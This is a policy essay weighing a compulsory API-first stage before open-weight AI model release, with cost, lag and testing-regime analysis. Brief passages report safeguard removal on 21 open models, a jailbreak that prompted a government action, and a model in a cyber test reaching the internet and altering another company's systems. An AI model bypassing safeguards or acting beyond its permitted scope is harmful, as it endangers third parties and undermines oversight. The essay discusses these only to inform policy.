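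Among researchers, Seger and colleagues come closest to proposing a compulsory stage. They write that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially", and they recommend staged release as one alternative. They also say that regulation could specify when a developer may open-source a model, and that governments could enforce this through licences or fines. Combined, these ideas would produce a compulsory stage, but the paper does not settle on a particular mix of policies. It also does not claim that the models of 2023 were already too dangerous to publish.

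The proposal in Congress closest to an API-first stage was the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King put forward in April of that year. The framework, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, would have required a licence before release for models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. The regulator could license a low-risk model for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. A developer might have started with the narrower licence and obtained the wider one later, which would have worked much like an API-first stage. But the framework did not provide for this progression, and a developer could have released a low-risk model openly from the start.

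The senators then turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, lists a 90-day window for reviewing a model's safeguards and a presumption of approval, but no licence tiers. A 2025 bill would instead make participation in federal testing a condition of any deployment, including open release, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

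The main recent argument for compulsory vetting is *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from Third Way, a centre-left American think tank. It calls for an independent evaluation of every frontier model before release, with a power to block those that fail. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block or release would be time-bound and as reversible as possible, and the paper says the process should not be so onerous that it deters responsible competitors.

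Sexton considers two kinds of evaluator: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models, and private auditors licensed by the government. He would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. He acknowledges that a president could misuse power given to CAISI, and that auditors paid by AI companies could approve models without real scrutiny. His plan stages access by type of user, but it does not require a period of API access before a developer publishes weights.

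Other proposals go further than an API-first stage. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants mandatory reviews to cover open models, with a ban on those that fail. He argues such a ban could work because it would reach the sites and cloud companies that distribute and run the models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a system in which developers would need approval for API access as well as for publishing weights. They think the US Constitution's free speech protection probably does not cover weights, but that an agency would need new authority from Congress. They also warn that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

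None of these proposals is a general requirement to host a model first and publish it later. Their sponsors have therefore not had to defend how long the stage should last or what test should end it, and the example above shows that much depends on both.

### The replies on capture

Supporters of these neighbouring rules have answered the charge of capture partly by arguing that few developers would be affected. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, says that the safeguards would cover only the largest and most advanced models. Training costs support this argument. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023 and expected it to reach $1 billion to $10 billion. Volunteer groups don't have budgets that large, and a developer that does can presumably afford to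 rent servers for a few months.

But the number of developers covered is a poor measure of the effect on competition. A handful of open-weight developers may supply thousands of startups, and they also put pressure on closed developers' prices. The argument that the law covers only a few rich companies will also weaken with time. If Toner is right that a given capability keeps getting cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will eventually miss dangerous models trained on modest budgets. A threshold based on capability would catch them, but it would also cover more small developers each year.

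Defenders also argue that the present system already concentrates power. Seger and colleagues point out that AI companies are unelected, choose their own auditors and decide which researchers get access. Even an honest academic may therefore be working on questions that the company has, in effect, selected. Sexton adds that the US government already decides which models reach the market, without a predictable process. He cites its June action against Anthropic's Fable 5, which followed another company's report of a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order.

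This is a good reason for a statute, but not necessarily for an API-first stage. A closed developer under such a law would still choose its customers, set its prices and decide when to withdraw a model. The law would make open developers behave like closed ones for a while, without taking any power away from the closed ones. To reduce their power, it would have to include something like the neutral body that Seger and colleagues suggest for deciding which researchers get access, though some power would then move to whoever appoints that body.

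The broadest reply is that capture threatens every safety rule, so it is a reason to draft carefully rather than do nothing. Drug companies lobby, for example, but that isn't generally treated as a reason to abolish drug approval. Seger and colleagues warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, but they still think intervention is necessary because publishing a dangerous model can't be undone. This reply is convincing against people who treat the risk of capture as settling the matter.

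Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue, its usage data and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not it improves security. A company that keeps those gains, and does not suffer the harm to defenders who lack the model, may want more restriction than is good for the public. A rule on incident reporting offers companies no comparable gains. An API-first stage therefore needs stronger protection against lobbying than most safety rules do, and the legislators whom the companies lobby would have to write that protection.

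Defenders' best answer is probably that Congress can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall dangerous weights. This asymmetry is real but weaker in practice than it sounds, because the firms that gained from the law would lobby to keep it, and repeal would not bring back open developers that had closed. An expiry date in the statute would make that lobbying harder, since the firms would have to persuade Congress to renew the law, but it would not reverse the closures.

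## The case for testing models without an API-first stage

Many people who want binding safety rules for AI would require tests of capable models before release but let developers choose how to release them, without making them run servers or wait a fixed period. The proposals differ mainly in what happens when a model does badly on the tests.

### Test, then explain the decision

The mildest proposal comes from critics of restrictions on open models. The AI Frontiers essay proposes that, if necessary, developers share the findings of an outside evaluation with a body such as CAISI and document their release decision. Officials would get early warning but could not veto the release. California's SB 53 already requires part of this. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, before releasing a powerful new model, large developers must publish a report that explains the decision and discloses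 whether outsiders took part in testing.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

In a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) describes this as closer to an advisory process than a mandatory one. She thinks it is workable for most risks but weak for catastrophic ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. It is weaker still for open weights, because a developer that ignored a warning can't withdraw them after release.

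### One test for open and closed models

Other proposals attach consequences to the test. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would allow open and closed models into the American market only if they pass, and Amodei (2026) also wants mandatory testing for both.

During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the same tests just because Meta plans to publish its weights.

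He also answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Users can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, he says, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. That is a good reason to require safeguards on both kinds of model, but it doesn't make the safeguards equally durable. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and could modify every one to bypass its protections.

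### Duties for whoever controls the next decision

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would spread the duties more widely. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he notes that open release divides control among several parties. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. A site such as Hugging Face distributes the files, another company builds the model into a product, and a user decides what to do with the product. Buytaert would hold each party responsible for its own decisions. Distributors, for example, would have to show where a file came from and that nobody had tampered with it.

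In his example of a coding agent, the model can write a command that deletes a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions that the product's builder gave the agent. A rule about permissions should therefore apply to the builder.

Buytaert once wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for software. He now thinks cars are a better comparison, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

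This division also helps with a gap Khan finds in OpenAI's blueprint. A developer can't report incidents involving weights it no longer controls, but a company running the model in a product often could. The scheme is much weaker against someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital, because that person is both the builder and the user and won't obey a rule about permissions.

Buytaert allows for such cases. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the answer to two questions was yes:

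1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than move access to another country or distributor?

By "catastrophic" he means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems, so ordinary fraud would not count. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would.

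### Monitor first and restrict on evidence

The US government considered a similar approach in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* called for federal agencies to collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs and possible responses. They would also test the leading closed models for early warning of risks. NTIA did not rule out later restrictions, but it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

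It also warned against relying on a model's size. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, but a federal definition of powerful models covered only the larger model.

Since then, the government has done much of the monitoring. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, in November 2025 and found that it lagged behind the leading American models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In July, British and American evaluators published results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

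NTIA's method depends on officials setting thresholds beforehand for the evidence that would justify a restriction, but no published federal rule does that for open weights. The testing framework that the White House showed to companies in August covered only closed models and did not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that officials were preparing to add open models once they reached frontier level.

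### One model, two tests

A law that requires every capable model to pass the same test and does not mention APIs can still keep open-weight models off the market, depending on what the test measures.

A hypothetical model completes a simulated cyberattack in 40 of 100 attempts when its safeguards are off. If the developer hosts the model, filters and account bans stop all but four of those 40 successes. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers remove the safeguards and still succeed 40 times.

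| Test | Offered through an API | Published as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone, limit of 50 successes | 40: passes | 40: passes |
| Capability alone, limit of 5 successes | 40: fails | 40: fails |
| Risk after safeguards, limit of 5 successes | 4: passes | 40: fails |

A capability test gives both versions the same result at any limit the regulator sets, while a test of risk after safeguards gives them different results at any limit from four to 39.

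More generally, let c be the model's success rate without safeguards, s the share of successes that a host's safeguards prevent, and L the legal limit. The developer may offer the model through an API but may not publish its weights whenever

c × (1 − s) ≤ L < c

When s is 90%, a hosted model can be 10 times as capable at the attack as an open one and still pass. If closed developers improve their safeguards until s is 95%, a hosted model can be 20 times as capable, so the gap between what they may offer and what open developers may publish would double without any change in the law.

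Current proposals come close to this wording. One option in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let an agency act when an assessment finds that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, "even taking active safeguards into account". It would also hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI assess a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the deployed system. Under either proposal, an open developer might find that hosting was the only way to pass, although neither document requires a developer to run an API.

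The choice of test could determine whether Kimi K3 or the leading American closed models rank as more dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With their safeguards off, the most capable American closed models reached step 28.5 on average, while K3 reached step 17. On capability alone, K3 was the less dangerous model. But the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If the American safeguards work well, K3 would rank as more dangerous on a test of risk with safeguards in place.

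For an open developer, failing such a test could be worse than a 60-day API-first stage, because a model whose safeguards users can remove will keep failing however long the developer waits. The developer would have to make the model itself less capable of harm, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, or persuade the regulator to change the test.

### A real difference in risk, compared with what?

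Supporters of the safeguards test can reply that the weights fail because publishing them is more dangerous than offering the model through an API. In the example, an attacker who downloads the model succeeds ten times as often as one who uses the API, and a regulator set up to measure that danger should not ignore the difference.

This reply is valid but incomplete, because it compares the published model only with a hosted version of itself. An attacker would compare it with the models already available for download. If the best of those completes the simulated attack 35 times in 100, publishing the new one adds five successes, not 36. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, had similar cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Stopping an American company from publishing a model of the same strength would therefore do little for cybersecurity,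 though the model might be more dangerous in some other field.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, then concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard shifts as existing models change, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight.

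The objection is serious because if each new model may add five successes to the best one available, 13 releases could take attackers from 35 successes to 100 without any release failing the test. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total increase over a year. It would still have to raise the baseline whenever a foreign developer published a stronger model, or it would be comparing American models with an outdated baseline.

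Evaluators would also have to decide which models belong in the baseline. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on the simulated network. But four publicly available closed models had already completed the whole attack in earlier tests. Buytaert would include closed models in the comparison, which is fair only if it measures what an attacker can get those models to do despite their safeguards.

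Even under a careful comparison, open developers could publish a model that matched what people can already download, but the first open model with a new dangerous skill would fail the test. The AI Frontiers essay objects to this arrangement, in which closed models are at the frontier and open ones are behind it. Still, this seems the most defensible version of the test, because it concentrates restrictions on the releases that add the most risk and doesn't make open developers prove that they control copies they have given away.

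### Hosting, delay and control of the test

Testing models without a compulsory API stage means developers don't have to host them, unless the test requires safeguards that depend on hosting. A university group could send its model to evaluators without ever running a public service.

Testing models without an API-first stage also removes the fixed wait, but testing could still produce the "long queues" that Kahn reported Sacks predicting. OpenAI proposes a legal deadline, after which the developer may release the model even if CAISI hasn't finished. Khan points out that the rule would then be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Her suggestion makes more sense for weights than for hosted models, because an evaluator who finishes late can still get a hosted model withdrawn. But allowing extensions only for weights would mean that open developers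 sometimes waited longer than closed ones.

Developers would still face the cost of being tested, though the price of an evaluation is not yet known. Khan compares the requirement to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or with public money. Khan thinks government staff could do the evaluations, since there are only about five frontier developers. Either arrangement could spare a small developer the bill, if the law were written that way.

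Public funding would not determine who writes the test. Khan argues that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime, and under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with frontier developers on some of the hardest measurements. The choice between testing capability and testing risk after safeguards could easily end up in a technical document, where few legislators would notice it. If a closed developer could get the test of risk after safeguards adopted, it would not need to lobby for an API-first law to keep rivals from publishing their weights.

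## Whether small developers can afford to host a model and wait

An API-first stage would require the developer to run a public service and to wait before publishing the weights, neither of which testing alone requires. The critics' claim about servers is weaker than their claim about waiting. At late-2026 prices, the chips for one copy of a trillion-parameter model cost roughly $200,000 for six months, while a six-month delay could use up most of the period in which an open model is competitive.

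### What the developer would have to run

Running a model requires enough chips to hold all of its weights in fast memory, with room left for the text of each user's conversation. Serving more people at once takes more chips.

Observing how people use the model, which is the point of the stage, adds further work. The developer would need account checks so that someone it bans can't easily return under another name. It would need software to flag suspicious requests and people to review them and decide what to do. It would also have to support its users and keep the service running.

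Security would be a new expense for many open developers. A group that publishes its model's weights on the day it finishes doesn't need to protect them, but during an API-first stage it would have to keep them from outsiders who want them. If the stage were compulsory, a leak like Stable Diffusion's might also be an offence.

Security and monitoring staff are largely a fixed cost, because even a service with 50 users needs someone to read the alerts.

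### The smallest possible service

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 chips. Providers usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so the developer would rent two servers. Their 16 chips have 1,280 GB in total, which leaves 280 GB for users' conversations.

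EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two series measure different things, but together they give a rough range. At those prices, renting 16 chips for six months (about 4,380 hours) would cost between $192,000 and $247,000.

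Staff would probably cost more. If the law required someone to be on duty at all times, a developer would need about five people to cover the 168 hours in a week, allowing for holidays. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, six months of staffing would cost about $500,000.

| Item | 60 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips at $2.74 an hour | $63,000 | $192,000 |
| 16 chips at $3.53 an hour | $81,000 | $247,000 |
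| Five staff (assumed salaries) | $164,000 | $500,000 |

The six-month total is roughly $700,000 to $750,000, before the legal and evaluation costs covered in the next section. The 60-day figure for staff is optimistic, since few people would take a job for two months. If the law accepted automatic monitoring plus one reviewer during working hours, the six-month staff bill would fall to about $100,000. The wording of the monitoring duty could therefore matter more to a small developer than the price of chips.

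Chip prices could also change quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that sellers were facing a sudden oversupply, so the October prices may already be too high. But the largest models need more chips than the example includes. Tunguz lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need at least 40 chips, which would cost $480,000 to $618,000 for six months. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve that cost, usually with some loss of accuracy.

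Holding a copy in memory no longer requires a data centre. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), so the computers read a small part of the weights at a time. This setup could serve an office, but a public service would need more hardware.

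### Serving many users

A popular model needs many copies, but its users also bring in revenue. Meta charged developers $1.25 per million tokens they sent to Muse Spark 1.1 and $4.25 per million tokens it produced, according to Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026). If users send three tokens for every one they receive, the average price is $2 per million. At that price, our hypothetical developer would have to sell 96 billion to 124 billion tokens in six months to cover the rent on one copy, which means processing 6,100 to 7,800 tokens a second, day and night.

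A firm with thousands of business customers could plausibly reach that volume, but a university group probably couldn't. If 1,000 researchers each used five million tokens, the group would earn $10,000, or about 5% of the rent.

The developer could also struggle to charge enough. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can use advertising revenue to subsidise running their models, while other labs depend on API sales and subscriptions. An open developer has an advantage during the stage because no other host can offer the same model, but customers can still choose a similar one.

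High demand is financially riskiest for a group that wants to offer its model free, because every new user adds to the bill. A law could let a small developer run one copy and put any users beyond its capacity on a waiting list, which would keep the chip bill at the minimum. But a service with 200 users will reveal fewer kinds of misuse than one with two million, so limiting users to cut costs would also make the stage less useful for safety.

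### Paying an inference host to run the stage

A small developer doesn't need to build any of this if it can hire an inference host, such as Together AI or Fireworks. The developer would give the host the model's weights under a confidentiality agreement. The host would load them onto its servers, check accounts, bill users and pass reports of misuse to the developer. When the stage ended, the developer would publish the weights, and any other host could offer the model.

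Hosting companies already do the technical part of this work. On the day Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, it listed Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI as places where developers could use the model. Preparing a model of that size takes time, so some of these companies probably received the weights in advance, though Meta doesn't mention this.

Hosts generally charge by the token for a shared service or by the hour for chips reserved for one customer. The October rental prices give a rough floor for the hourly option. If a host added 50% for software and support, six months would cost $288,000 to $371,000. That is about half the cost of the do-it-yourself version, because the host already employs people to watch its systems overnight. If five people cover 50 models, each model's share of the $500,000 is $10,000.

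With a shared service, a host might charge the developer nothing and keep part of the revenue instead. This suits a model that customers are waiting for. For an obscure research model, the host would probably want a guaranteed minimum payment.

There are several reasons why a host might refuse, or why a developer might not want to hire one:

- **Liability.** The ban on dangerous open models that MacCarthy proposes would extend to the companies that host them. If an API-first law also made hosts answerable for what users do, a host earning about $100,000 from a contract would have little reason to accept the risk of a lawsuit over a major cyberattack. The law would also have to say who is at fault if the weights leak from the host's servers.
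- **Exclusivity.** A host that is the only seller of a new model has a temporary monopoly, and it could press a small developer to extend the arrangement after the stage. The developer could hire two or three hosts to keep some competition, but every extra copy is another place from which the weights could leak.
- **Dependence on a rival.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out servers and also develop models. Amazon made Ergo, which was the best American open-weight model in early December. A developer that used Amazon's cloud would be trusting a competitor with its unreleased weights and could reveal how much demand there is for them. Specialist hosts reduce this problem, though some of them may rent their own chips from the large clouds.

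The first of these is the most serious, because a developer can negotiate over exclusivity or choose another cloud, but it can't contract out of a liability rule that makes every host refuse. If the law accepts rented hosting and limits the host's liability to its own mistakes, the infrastructure claim is mostly wrong for any organisation that can afford to train a trillion-parameter model. The host's bill of about $300,000 to $400,000 would add at most 4% to the cost of training, even at $10 million, the low end of Seger and colleagues' estimate.

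### How far behind users would be

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what researchers measure and when they start counting. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's benchmark score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

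On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Its score was fixed, so it fell another day behind with each day that passed. The same would happen to a model held back by law.

Suppose a closed model reaches some level of ability and an open developer matches it L months later. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, people who run their own copies are L months behind the closed frontier. If it must first offer the model through an API for T months, they are L + T months behind when they get them.

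Other estimates of L are mostly longer than Raschka's for Kimi. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months in July, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's cyber index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two cyber estimates come from different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap widened.

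| Estimate | Lag now | With a 60-day stage | With a six-month stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Raschka, best American open model | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, general average | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| AISI, cyber skills | 4–7 months | 6–9 months | 10–13 months |
| Barry, cyber skills | 6–7 months | 8–9 months | 12–13 months |

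The first two rows use the lag on the day the weights came out. All rows assume that the developer would otherwise have published as soon as the model was ready, which is sometimes false. For example, Moonshot waited 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights, so the model was only about 84 days behind when it first appeared. A 60-day stage would have raised its lag at publication by 49 days, from 95 to 144.

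The extra lag would matter much less to some users than to others. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but differ on longer ones. A company that sorts invoices with an open model may not notice a 60-day wait, but a security team that needs to match the newest attack tools might.

The calculation also changes if the law covers only American developers. Ergo was already about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. With a six-month stage it would have been about nine months behind, and most people who wanted to run their own model would presumably have chosen Kimi. They would have lost little time, and the delay would instead have hurt the American open-weight developers who lost them as users.

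### What the delay is worth

A six-month delay matters because models lose their value quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls about 3.6-fold (the square root of 13) in six months, so a job that costs $1,000 when the stage begins would cost about $280 when it ends. There is then less reason to want the delayed model, because newer models do the same work for less and its own running cost doesn't fall as fast.

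This gives a rough answer to the question of how much of a model's useful life the stage would take up. Suppose that the value of having the model falls as fast as the price of equivalent work. The share of its lifetime value that falls within a stage of T years is then

1 − 13^(−T)

For the 11 days that Moonshot waited, the share is 7%. For 60 days it is 34%, and for six months it is 72%.

These percentages overstate the loss, because people can use the model through its API during the stage. The loss falls on those who need their own copy, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company or a startup that wants to retrain the model. If half of the model's value comes from uses that require a copy, a 60-day stage reduces the total value by 17% and a six-month stage by 36%.

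The assumption that a model's value falls 13-fold each year is also pessimistic. Companies build products around a model, and many will not switch every time a cheaper one appears. If value halves each year instead, the losses drop to about 5% for a 60-day wait and 15% for a six-month wait.

In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the stage stopped being worthwhile once it cost more than $200 million per model, or a tenth of the benefits of publication. A wait of about a month would reach that limit if a model's value fell 13-fold a year, as would a wait of nearly four months if its value halved each year. A legislator who wants a six-month stage therefore needs either a higher estimate of the harm it prevents or evidence that open models stay valuable for longer than prices suggest.

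A cheaper host wouldn't reduce this loss, because none of it is a hosting cost. The loss grows with every extra week of the stage, so the length of the stage is the most important term for anyone trying to protect small developers.

### Meta's voluntary stage

Meta's Muse Spark models are an example of an API-first release by a company that can afford one. In April 2026, Meta offered the first version to selected partners through a private API preview and said it hoped to open-source future versions (Fortune, 2026). It opened version 1.1 to developers generally on 9 July. On 5 August, it released version 1.2 as the model behind a new programming tool (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*).

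Meta published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, after the public had waited 71 days. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. A compulsory 60-day stage would not have delayed the release, and a six-month stage would have delayed it by about 16 weeks.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced the next version on 2 September, 43 days before the weights of 1.2 came out. Meta could give away the older model because its paying customers already had a better one. A small developer that trains one large model a year has no newer version to sell in the meantime.

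An API-first law would also need a rule for changes made to the weights before release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was going to publish the weights, so the published model differed from the one its customers had been using. Restarting the clock whenever the weights changed would give developers a reason not to fix problems late in the stage, but otherwise a developer could publish a version that nobody had observed in use. A sensible rule might allow changes without restarting the clock if evaluators confirm that they have not made the model more dangerous, though this would add another test.

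Meta said Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model when it appeared. Ergo's weights came out 47 days later, and by 3 December Ergo held that position in Raschka's comparison. If the law had made Meta alone wait a further 60 days, its model would never have led. If the law had delayed both companies equally, their order would have stayed the same, and only closed and foreign developers would have gained on them.

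### Three developers under the same rule

The same stage would affect a closed lab, a well-funded open-weight firm and a non-profit very differently.

| | Closed lab | Well-funded open-weight firm | Non-profit with no service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Already runs an API | Can expand or rent a service | Must build or rent one |
| Extra cost of a minimal six-month service | Close to zero | About $750,000 at most, partly offset by sales | About $300,000 to $750,000, with few sales |
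| Effect of the wait | None on its own products | Slower adoption, but exclusive API sales | Its main product arrives late |

The closed lab gains from its rivals' delay. During those six months, anyone who wants to run a comparable new model privately would have to use an older model or one that the law doesn't cover.

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, is an example of a well-funded open-weight firm. It had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026 (CAISI, 2026). A $750,000 service would cost less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Exclusive API sales might even help such firms attract investors. Hedlin notes that some open-weight labs have trouble raising capital because they give their weights away. But these labs can already choose a period of exclusivity when it suits them, as Moonshot did, so a law would only add waiting time that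 they didn't want.

Non-profits are in the weakest position, although many wouldn't be covered by the requirement. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists EleutherAI and Ai2, a research institute, among the groups that publish training data and code as well as weights. A 32-billion-parameter model from such a group would fit on one 80 GB chip, which costs $12,000 to $15,000 for six months, but the model would probably be too weak to reach a sensible coverage threshold.

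The hard case is a non-profit that trains a much larger model. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A group like this can use millions of dollars' worth of computing time without ever having that much cash, and a grant of supercomputer time may not pay for security staff or a contract with an inference host. For a non-profit with a cash budget of $5 million a year, paying a host would take 6% to 7% of the budget and self-hosting about 15%, unless public money paid for the hosting.

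An API would also be a poor substitute for what such a group makes, because researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or change how it was trained need the weights. A cheap host would spare the non-profit most of the infrastructure cost, but its researchers would still have to wait the whole stage for the weights.

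## What AI safety rules cost developers to follow

Developers would also have to pay for legal work and testing, on top of hosting. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) suggests these costs would be small, estimating that EU requirements would cost the developer of a general-purpose model between 0.07% and 1.34% of its total investment in the model. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, released the memo during the final negotiations over the AI Act and used it to argue for stricter rules.

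The memo prices Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which was the most demanding text then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), it counts three costs:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five extra employees work for three months at San Francisco salaries.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** Outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days, and the developer also pays a flat fee and lends some of its own staff. The memo allows for a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation.
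- **Documentation and a quality management system, €360,000.** A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for checking its own work. The memo uses the same figure for a model of any size.

Compliance costs rise with model size because larger models need longer evaluations and are more likely to fail the first one, but these costs rise much more slowly than the investment in the model.

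| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the top row to the bottom, investment grows about 33-fold, while compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold. The memo presents this as good news because the costs are negligible at the frontier, but critics of such rules complain about this same pattern.

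The low percentages depend heavily on the investment column. The Future Society assumes that a developer buys its chips outright and spends €41 million a year on staff, half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. At 10^24 FLOP, staff costs make up two-thirds of the investment. A university group that rents its chips would spend far less, so the same compliance cost would be a larger percentage of its investment.

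Renting chips has also become cheap. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.9 million and 10^26 about $190 million, not counting failed runs and experiments. A group with $5 million in total could therefore train the smaller model, and the memo's €824,000 (about $890,000) would be 18% of its budget. A lab that spends $5 billion on a 10^26 model would pay about 0.03% of that amount.

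The final AI Act also added duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A developer at 10^24 FLOP normally does not have to run the evaluations that made up more than half of the memo's cost estimate, so its actual cost is probably well below €824,000. Above 10^25 FLOP, the memo is still a reasonable guide to the cost of evaluation, but it does not include the cost of incident reporting.

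### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

Much larger cost estimates for the AI Act, €400,000 per company and 17% of the cost of an AI system, have circulated since 2021. Both come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which CEPS and two consultancies carried out in late 2020.

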